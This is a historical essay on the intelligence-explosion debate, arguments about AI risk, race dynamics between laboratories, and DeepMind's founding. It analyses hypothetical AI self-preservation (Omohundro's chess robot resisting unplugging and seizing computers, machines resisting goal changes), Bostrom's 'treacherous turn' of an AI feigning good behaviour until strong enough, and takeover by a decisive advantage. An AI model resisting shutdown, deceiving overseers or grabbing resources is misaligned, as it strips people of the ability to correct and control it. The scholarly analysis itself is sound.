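The other two groups took up nearer-term problems. One foresaw malicious software that could learn about people and organisations over long periods before acting in secret, and asked for defensive research before criminals tried it. It also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty. The other considered who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people would respond to machines that appear to have feelings.

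In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that most of the panel saw no great urgency and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the study, a much longer project, back to the panel.

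### Chalmers' premises and Hutter's observers

The panel had wanted a more careful statement of the idea, and Chalmers supplied one the next year. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one far beyond that. Chalmers then argued from three premises, each of which holds only if no defeater intervenes:

1. There will be AI before long, by which he meant within centuries.
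2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He supported the first premise with arguments from the brain and from evolution. For the second, he argued that people can usually extend the method that produced the first AI. If they built it with machine learning, for example, they could probably improve the learning algorithm and let the system learn for longer.

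The third premise rests on what he called the proportionality thesis. In its simplest form, an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. That is about half a century if each generation takes a year, or less than a year if each takes a week. So even if the thesis is true, generations must also be short for "soon after" to mean anything like an explosion.

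Chalmers sorted the ways the argument could fail into three groups. Structural obstacles would make a premise false. Intelligence might have an upper limit, the process might never take off, returns might diminish, or designers might get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change improves the design although a very different design would be better. Correlation obstacles would let one ability explode while the abilities people care about stayed behind. Manifestation obstacles are defeaters in the strict sense, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers called the proportionality thesis perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. In his 2012 reply to 26 contributions about his paper, he was mildly disappointed by how little attention they had given the thesis.

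One of the commentators, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, accepted nearly everything Chalmers had said but asked what exactly would explode. Hutter imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world, on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no explosion, because their clocks speed up too. People outside notice the acceleration, and for a while they can record events and study them in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually they can follow nothing, partly because perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, and they can no longer recognise what they see as intelligence.

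This makes an intelligence explosion hard to define, but it doesn't protect the people outside one. Hutter distinguished an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers take up more and more matter. He thought the first would be interesting to watch. In the second, people would soon be competing with superior minds for resources, and could at best run away for a time. People who want early warning should therefore measure things they can see from outside, such as computing speed and the use of energy and materials, rather than rely on recognising intelligence.

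### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

After the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the proportionality thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI can use mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more mental work. Yudkowsky asked how large these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" would be.

He used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to explain why the amount matters. Whether the reaction grew depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away when *k* is below 1 and grows without further help when *k* is above 1. The reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, which allows about 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold rise. It grew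 so slowly only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6 percent, came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Yudkowsky used the reactor only to illustrate three possible outcomes. The first is a "fizzle", in which returns are so poor that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. For example, if the benefit of work is only its logarithm, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 6.908. Adding that gain to the original work raises the yield to 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. In that case, a million copies of von Neumann would accomplish little more than one, and building them would not be worth the cost.

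In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI speeds up growth gradually as it takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "explosion", a single AI gets large returns quickly, because it can rewrite its software or obtain many more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favoured the view that intelligence would explode but treated the question as open. Nobody understood thinking as well as Fermi had understood neutrons when he calculated in advance the point at which a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. Each side could also fit its story to the same facts about human evolution, chess programs and computer chips. Yudkowsky wanted everyone to write down a definite curve of returns and say which historical observations would prove it wrong. He hoped this could settle roughly how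 large the returns are, but not when an explosion would occur. His request was reasonable, and recent estimates of returns to AI research partly meet it.

### Objections that could stop an explosion

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that scientific progress slows as scientists go deeper into a natural system, because they need increasingly specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) quotes their account of this "complexity brake", which they expected to hold back the understanding of the mind in particular.

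Yudkowsky, by contrast, had already argued in his debate with Hanson that understanding a subject sometimes makes it simpler. Alchemists memorised long lists of things they could do with acid, and the work became much easier once chemists understood the reactions. He also thought that a thousand scientists who had between them read every paper in a field could do far less than one mind that had read them all and could connect their contents directly. If he was right, part of what slows progress is how little any one person can learn in a lifetime, and a machine would not have that limit. But understanding the mind may not make the work easier, as it did in chemistry. If the difficulty of further progress always rises faster than the ability of the machines working on it, there will be no explosion.

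Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, made the general point about diminishing returns with a case like Chalmers' own, in which each improvement is half the size of the last. How much this limits a machine depends on how steeply the gains shrink. Suppose that the first redesign makes it 50 percent better:

| Each gain, compared with the one before | Highest level the machine approaches |
|---|---|
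| One half | 2 times the starting level |
| Nine tenths | 6 times |
| 99 hundredths | 51 times |
| The same size | no limit |

Walsh's case is the first row, which would rule out an explosion. Returns also diminish in the third row, but a machine that started at the level of a good researcher would still end up far beyond any human. Showing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion, and Walsh gave no figure for how steeply they diminish.

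Participants in the discussion of a later post, *Rebooting the Singularity*, raised the same problem for copies of AI researchers. A company that hires more engineers has to accept weaker ones, whereas every copy of an excellent engineer is excellent. One participant accepted that a few copies might do a few times the work but expected the returns to fall as the number of copies grew.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement, and that this will produce a break in human history. He takes seriously the doubts about whether "general intelligence" means anything definite, but he argues mainly against the claim of accelerating growth. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times, from 3,500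 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

This is good evidence that faster chips won't be enough by themselves. It leaves room for better algorithms. Yudkowsky had discussed a similar contrast in chess, where a program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain, while people seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they study. The figures also don't settle what happens when the machines design the chips. Suppose that ability *I* is the logarithm of hardware *H*, as Thorstad's evidence suggests, and that the percentage growth of hardware is proportional to the ability of its designers:

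*I* = ln *H*

d(ln *H*)/d*t* = *kI*

Since ln *H* equals *I*, the second line becomes d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and ability grows exponentially despite the poor returns from hardware. (Hardware then follows the *A* × log *A* equation that Ord described.) To rule out an explosion, Thorstad also needs the second line not to hold, for instance because chips become harder to improve at a rate that offsets the designers' growing ability. Hanson had argued in 1998 that this was already happening.

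Walsh considered it among the strongest objections that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, had made machines much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself, which people had done with great effort. He added that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

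If machines could never improve the methods that produced them, there would be no feedback loop and so no explosion. But nobody had trained those speech recognisers to do AI research, which a machine might learn to do. The comparison with people is also weak, because people can't edit their own neurons. Walsh described the systems of 2016 correctly, but coding agents have since begun to raise the productivity of AI research, so the objection now concerns how much further they can raise it.

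A low limit on intelligence would also prevent an explosion. Walsh saw no reason to think either that humans are close to such a limit or that it is far above them. The physical limits, at least, seem distant. Yudkowsky noted that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. It is much less certain how much cleverer, rather than just faster, a mind could become.

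### Objections that only slow it down or change its shape

Some of Walsh's other arguments do not rule out a dangerous explosion. He pointed out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence "explodes" depends on how one measures it. This is a fair complaint against phrases such as "10 percent more intelligent", and Chalmers' proportionality thesis has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a scale. But if a machine can finish a year's research in an afternoon, people will have only an afternoon to respond, however they measure its intelligence.

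Walsh also argued, adapting a remark of Vinge's, that a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess, so speed cannot replace every other ability. This is a good answer to people who expect intelligence to appear once computers are fast enough, but it has less force when the machine can already do research, because more speed would then mean faster research. Yudkowsky observed that a processor running at 2 gigahertz carries out about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Such a machine could do a great deal of thinking in a week, although faster thinking would not speed up experiments in the physical world.

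Walsh saw no reason why the growth of machine intelligence should run away at the human level in particular. He suspected that people who thought so were flattering themselves, as people had before Copernicus and Darwin, but he allowed that there might be a tipping point somewhere else. The important threshold is presumably the ability to do AI research. A machine could reach it while still being worse than people at many other things, or could beat people at most things without reaching it. Putting the threshold elsewhere changes the date and the warning signs but doesn't rule out an explosion.

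Computational complexity limits what any machine can do. Some problems have no general solution, and others get harder so quickly that even exponentially faster computers make little progress on them. Walsh conceded that many of these results are about the worst cases, and that AI researchers usually look for shortcuts that work well enough in practice. People face the same limits and still design aircraft and computer chips. A machine would only have to find better shortcuts than people do, though Walsh was right that some problems may have no good ones.

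In 2016 Walsh predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, even if people had to program much of that ability "painfully ourselves". He thought that in that case the effects on society might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists expected, but he wanted people to start planning at once for what AI would do to work and war.

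## The case against haste, 2008 to 2014

A slow takeoff would give people more time, but it would not ensure that machines had good aims or stop rival laboratories from cutting corners. While Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about speed, other writers restated the claims about aims, lead time and competition more precisely, so that critics could identify which assumption might be wrong.

### The chess robot and the plug

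In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with a harmless goal could still be harmful. He expected that advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, keep their goals, protect themselves and gather resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that a machine will have them unless its designers deliberately counteract them.

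*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture Omohundro gave in March 2008, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if nobody interferes, but there is a 30 percent chance its owner will soon unplug it. If it does nothing, it can expect 700 wins. If it can remove the danger in the time it would take to win 50 games, it can expect 950. A robot that always picks the action with the most expected wins will therefore protect itself, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Extra computers would also help it win, and it has no reason to care who owns them.

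Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Omohundro thought that a machine would resist changes to its goals, but he allowed a few exceptions. For instance, a machine in a conflict might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its goals and letting its opponent know, because a credible threat can deter an attack.

Good had seen in 1970 that the power switch was a poor safeguard. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his description of a machine that recommends its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who don't fear for their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. Omohundro explained why a machine would act this way. He recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while some people in his audiences stood up, red in the face, to argue with it.

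The logic is simple, but it applies only to a robot that cares about games beyond the present one, understands that people might switch it off, and has some way to stop them. A program that only picks the next move on a board meets none of these conditions. Omohundro expected powerful systems to come to pursue goals consistently because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and pay for the fuel each time. But a machine can be perfectly consistent and still care only about today. Burden and colleagues also point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously pursue goals consistently.

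Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligence tends to lead agents towards ethical behaviour. That is plausible among equals, who can help or punish one another, but a machine much stronger than everybody else would have less to gain from cooperating.

Designers might try to counteract the drive by rewarding the machine for letting people switch it off. Nate Soares and others found a problem with this, which Burden and colleagues describe. If the reward is too small, the machine resists shutdown, and if it is too large, the machine has a reason to behave badly enough that people switch it off. If the designers balance the reward so that the machine is indifferent, it can take enormous risks and force a shutdown whenever a risk goes badly. These results show that one obvious repair does not work, but they do not show that every repair would fail.

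### Aims have to come from somewhere

A machine with good aims would also have these drives. If its goal were to cure malaria, it would still protect itself and gather resources, and people might be glad that it did. Whether the drives are dangerous therefore depends on the machine's ultimate goal.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Burden and colleagues note that by intelligence he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Asking for only a million may not help, because the machine can never rule out a miscount and so could keep using more of the planet to check.

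The thesis is hard to deny on Bostrom's definition. A Kantian can still say that a fully rational being would be moral, but would have to mean more by "rational" than skill at planning. Even a sceptic who answered Yudkowsky's arguments on Econlib granted that AIs are not "automatically nice". But the thesis is only about what is possible, and leaves open how often people trying to build a helpful machine would end up with a paperclip maker.

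Yudkowsky (2006) drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for a book published in 2008. The paper begins with the ways people misjudge minds unlike their own. It cites an experiment in which psychologists told people about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When these people retold stories about the computer, they still tended to treat it as being in one place and doing one thing at a time.

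Yudkowsky also named the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean it will, because it would also need a motive to make them. People make the same mistake when they argue that AI will cure diseases or exterminate us simply because it could. The philosopher Colin Allen, in *Colin Allen on Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence"*, read this as a charge against anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome. That reading is too broad, since someone who predicts disaster commits the fallacy only by leaving out the motive, and Omohundro's drives were an attempt to supply one.

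Yudkowsky's main example of failure came from a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to value whatever produced it. Yudkowsky compared this with a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It sorted another 100 photographs perfectly but was useless in the field. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

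A machine that learned to value smiles could fail in the same way, but later and with worse results. While it was weak, it could produce smiles only by doing what people liked, so every test would go well. Once powerful enough, it might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the tank story does not apply to machines that learn from rewards in general, and he had already replaced his proposal with one that also used people's expressions of agreement. Even so, the example shows a real weakness in testing. A test samples a system's behavior only under the test's conditions, and those conditions change when the system becomes more capable.

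### Lead time

Yudkowsky thought that work on friendliness had to come first. In 2001 he had estimated that friendliness would add at most a tenth to the programming work. Five years later he wrote that people could not invent Friendly AI when they needed it and add it to a finished design. He feared that researchers would spend decades perfecting methods that could produce powerful AI but not safe AI, and would then have to start again. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which programmers saved space by storing years as two digits and companies later spent huge sums fixing it.

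In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute applied Bostrom's idea of differential technological development within AI research. They recommended that work on AI safety advance faster than work on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be a safe one. They did not claim to know when AI would arrive, but they wanted the safety work to be finished first.

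A hypothetical example shows why the policy appealed to people with little money or power. Suppose that superhuman AI needs 30,000 researcher-years of work and that making it safe needs another 1,500. If 1,000 people work on capability and 25 on safety, capability is ready in 30 years and safety in 60. Hiring 30 more safety researchers would cut the time for safety to about 27 years. To have safety ready first by slowing capability instead, somebody would have to persuade more than 500 capability researchers to stop working on it.

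The sum assumes that 55 people work more than twice as fast as 25. Yudkowsky doubted this in a 2013 post on whether slower economic growth would improve the chances of Friendly AI. He thought that safety depended more than capability did on a few deep ideas that build on one another, so hiring more people could not easily make up for having fewer years. The boundary between safety and capability research is also unclear, because a method that makes a system do what people want usually makes it more useful, and its owners may then deploy it sooner.

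### A race with numbers

Muehlhauser and Salamon's policy could produce a method for building safe AI, but a laboratory might not use that method if it took extra time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

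A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know. The last column gives the risk for two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

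| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (never above 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | *µ* ÷ *en* | 0 |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1/3 |
| Everyone's capability | the winner's lead ÷ *e* | 5/12 |

With *e* = 1, a team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level. When neither team knows anything and both are completely safe, each expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 0.549, but its payoff falls to 0.549 × 0.9 = 0.494. Neither team gains by lowering its safety, so both stay safe.

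If each team instead learns its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability, so only a team with the maximum of 2 is completely safe. A team with a capability of 0.5 would score −0.5 if it were completely safe, and it would always lose because its rival never scores below 0 in this equilibrium. With a safety level of 0.25, it scores 0.25 and wins a quarter of the time. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and one race in three ends in disaster.

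If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to beat a rival who is willing to abandon every precaution. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3 and still win. It needs a lead of 1 to be completely safe, and in three races out of four the lead is smaller than that. The total risk is 5/12, or about 42 percent.

The danger rises as the teams learn more, even though none of them has become more hostile or less skilled. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that learns it has a close rival has to take risks too. A team that learns it is far ahead doesn't offset the added danger, because it was already completely safe.

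The formulas give these risks for some other races:

| Race | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows only itself | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = ½, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger here increases when there are more teams or when skill matters less, and it decreases when there is less enmity between teams. In the last row, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own, so more information is not always more dangerous. The safest case in every row is the one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a government cannot impose that ignorance on laboratories.

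Armstrong and colleagues therefore put more weight on building trust, merging projects, and directing research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They saw that secrecy conflicts with trust. To check that everyone is keeping an agreement, rivals need the kind of information that makes an unrestrained race more dangerous, so a government that demands openness before it has any agreement could increase the danger.

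The model shows that a race can end in disaster even when every team understands the danger perfectly, but it cannot show how likely that is. Its most extreme assumption is full enmity, in which teams consider a rival's success as bad as human extinction. Few people would think this, though they may act as if they did if they don't believe extinction will happen. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team's progress. Readers discussing the paper in *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all. Either change could lower the risk considerably.

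In the model, a team with a large enough lead can be careful without losing, even when its rival would take any risk to win. Avi Parrack makes a similar argument about the present day in a paper summarised in Forethought's *Our research*. He argues that the United States could probably slow its most advanced AI work and still compete with China, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power.

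### Children with a bomb

Bostrom joined the claims together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He began with speed, which he expressed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Suppose that a team supplies 100 units of effort a year, and that the system later becomes able to supply 900 units of its own:

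| Situation | Effort a year | Effort needed per point | Points gained a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People work alone | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| The system helps | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| The system helps, but improvement gets harder | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| The system helps, and improvement gets easier | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |

Nobody can refute the equation, because recalcitrance is defined as whatever makes it true. It is still useful because it separates effort from recalcitrance, and people can try to estimate each. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply once a system did most of the work of improving itself, and he saw no strong reason to expect recalcitrance to rise as fast. He concluded that a takeoff would probably be explosive. Hanson's objections to Yudkowsky also apply here, and the equation does not resolve them.

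The speed of progress determines how much it matters to be first. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival is only about 19 percent more capable if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom thought a lead as large as the second could give a project a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to let it take control of the world. If its machine had bad aims, no rival machine would be strong enough to stop it.

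He also explained why people might see no warning. A weak machine with bad aims would have a reason to behave well, since its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It would stop cooperating only when it was strong enough to win, a change Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". *AI Risk & Opportunity* finds the idea in Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, where a program that has spread through computer networks fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Bostrom therefore considered a long record of good behaviour weak evidence of safety. This can make the theory hard to test, because a believer can read both good and bad behaviour as signs of danger. Researchers can get around this problem by looking for evidence other than behaviour, such as what is happening inside the machine, or by catching weaker systems trying to deceive people and failing.

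Near the end of the book, Bostrom compares humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". A sensible child would put the bomb down and find an adult, but here there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult to call. The image combines the claims about lead time and competition, because the children are too immature for what they are holding and one child's good sense does not protect the others. It also exaggerates, because a bomb is useful only for exploding, whereas AI becomes more useful before it becomes dangerous, which makes it much harder to stop developing.

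The first project's advantage can also become an argument for haste, because if whoever finishes first decides everything, careful people have a reason to try to finish first themselves. The Singularity Institute started with that plan, and some people still defend it. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that even a democratic international project probably would not do better than the institute of 2010 would have done, and would probably do much worse. But every group can convince itself that it is the careful one, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually raises the risk.

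### What delay would cost

For most of this period, people who opposed haste did not ask anyone to stop. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, people worried about extinction usually dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI, though many agreed that nobody should speed it up. Yudkowsky's chapter gives the familiar reason that slowing a technology takes far more cooperation than advancing one. One exception was Omohundro, whose advice to slow the building of such systems appeared in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014).

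If superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent deaths, any delay would mean that people die who could have been saved. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom had argued that civilisation could last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose less than one percent of what the future might hold. On that view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify almost any delay.

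People who count only those now alive would choose a shorter delay than people who also count future generations. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all deaths if it turned out well, so that about 1 percent of the people alive die in each year of delay. Suppose also that building it today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and that each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points, which outweighs the deaths during that year. By the eighth year, the cut is less than one point and no longer outweighs them. Someone who thinks that a year's delay loses only a billionth of the future's value would go on waiting for about 160 years.

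Given these figures, both groups would reject building the machine immediately. They would agree to do so if they counted only people now alive and if preparation removed very little of the remaining risk each year, say a hundredth. The dispute about delay is therefore partly about ethics and partly about whether safety research works.

Waiting also exposes people to other dangers. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom distinguished "state risks", which grow with the time spent in a vulnerable condition, from "step risks", which come from a particular transition. Asteroids are a state risk and building a superintelligence is a step risk. Delay adds to state risks but may reduce step risks. Natural hazards are too rare to justify much hurry. Nuclear war is a better reason to hurry, since humanity has lived with the threat for less than a century and nobody knows how much longer it can avoid such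 a war.

### Hardware that piles up

Delay could also make the eventual jump larger, as Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg explained in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If computers keep improving while people are still looking for the right software, whoever finds it can immediately run it on a great deal of cheap hardware. Suppose a project could afford to run 100 copies of a human-level AI researcher today, and the price of computing halves every two years. After a ten-year delay, the same money would pay for 3,200 copies. An earlier AI would have been scarce and expensive, giving people time to get used to it.

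Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that cheaper computing helps careless builders more than careful ones. In his 2008 chapter, he joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world "drops by one point" every eighteen months.

This is a good objection to a delay that stops software research and leaves the chip industry alone, but a poor one to a delay that slows both. Bostrom thought that slower progress in hardware would probably be a good thing. If AI companies pay for much of the progress in chips, a pause in AI would slow that progress too, and less hardware would pile up. Even where hardware does pile up, a faster takeoff may be safer if people know how to set the machine's aims by then than a slower one that happens before they do.

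### Preparing for unknown machines

Perhaps nobody can prepare for machines that do not exist, and those who try early can certainly plan for the wrong design. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times and prove each time that its goal had stayed the same. He thought neural networks were too opaque for this, but they became the dominant approach. Much of the theory from these years also models an AI as maximising a fixed, explicit measure of success, and a network trained on examples may not behave like that.

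Other preparations depend less on the design. The race model applies to any technology whose developers gain by cutting corners, and an agreement between rivals would be useful whatever they were building. Omohundro's argument gives engineers a reason to check whether a system resists being switched off, and they can do this as soon as there is a system that might resist.

Good suggested in 1982 that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems, including ethics, that they had failed to solve in 2,500 years. By the same reasoning, much safety work could wait because later machines would do it better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that waiting works for only some problems. People can leave a question to an aligned superintelligence if nothing irreversible happens before they have one, but they can't rely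 on it to align the first superintelligence or to stop somebody from seizing power while it is being built.

Work from these years offers two mechanisms by which going slower could produce more care, although a critic in Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* complains that supporters of delay cannot name any. Safety research could finish before capability research does, and teams under less pressure to win would give up fewer precautions. Delay would still be worthless unless somebody used it to pay for the research or negotiate with rivals.

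Being too early does not explain why so few people had done either. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting listed self-improvement among its topics and predicted a significant advance on at least one of them in a single summer. Yudkowsky pointed out that it did not mention safety, even to dismiss it.

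## The warning reaches the public and the laboratories, 2010 to 2015

In 2010, few people with money or scientific standing paid attention to the warning. Some of those few met at the Singularity Summit, the yearly conference of Yudkowsky's institute. One early result of these meetings was a company that set out to build general AI.

### The Summit and DeepMind

Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, spoke at the Summit in 2009. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an article from The Economist's magazine *1843*, he said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, gave a talk at the Summit. He was looking for money to start a company with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

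Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, as Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money*. Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year, and at a party in Thiel's house he used their shared love of chess to get Thiel's attention. Thiel and his firm soon invested £1.4 million in the new company, DeepMind, 70 percent of its initial £2 million. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also funded research on AI risk, invested in later rounds. A correction in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn, gives his fund's final stake as about 1 percent.

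DeepMind's founders knew the warning well. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Metz and colleagues write that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. The Singularity Institute had begun with much the same belief ten years earlier, but DeepMind had investors and, soon, working systems.

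Hassabis also passed the warning on. In about 2012 he met Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, who said he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to keep track of the technology.

By then large companies were becoming interested for commercial reasons. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than researchers had expected. They auctioned their services and stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. *Book review*, on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel, however, had liked DeepMind partly because it was unfashionable, and by late 2012 thought it too expensive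 and too mainstream.

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he saw as the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. But he decided to sell once rivals could pay so much for researchers. The founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any general AI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind in January 2014. Metz and colleagues report a price of $650 million.

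No earlier warning about AI had led a large company to do anything so concrete. But the ethics board did not meet until 14 August 2015, nineteen months after the sale. It met at SpaceX, next to Musk's office. Musk had lost his stake through the sale and was already discussing a rival laboratory.

### Hawking, Bostrom and Musk

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in *The Independent*, prompted by the new film *Transcendence*. They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would hardly just reply that it would leave the lights on, but that it was responding to AI in more or less that way. They complained that only a few small non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the problem.

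The comparison explains the claim about lead time well, since the aliens being decades away would not be a reason to ignore them. It works less well as evidence. The aliens have announced that they are coming, whereas sceptics doubted that superintelligence was coming at all, or at least within a few decades. People also build AI themselves, so they have some say in when it arrives.

This article documents the influence of Good and Vinge by crediting Good with the idea of machines that repeatedly improve their own design and Vinge with the word "singularity". It also weighs the dangers against the benefits and calls AI potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Eden quotes only the part about the worst outcome, and much of the press coverage was similarly one-sided.

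Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. Burden and colleagues credit it with bringing the subject to a wider audience, and think the publicity may have contributed to later growth in research and funding. In August Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat and compared its builders to a man in a story who summons a demon, sure he can control it. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race. *Superintelligence FAQ* collects these statements along with one by Bill Gates, who could not understand "why some people are not concerned".

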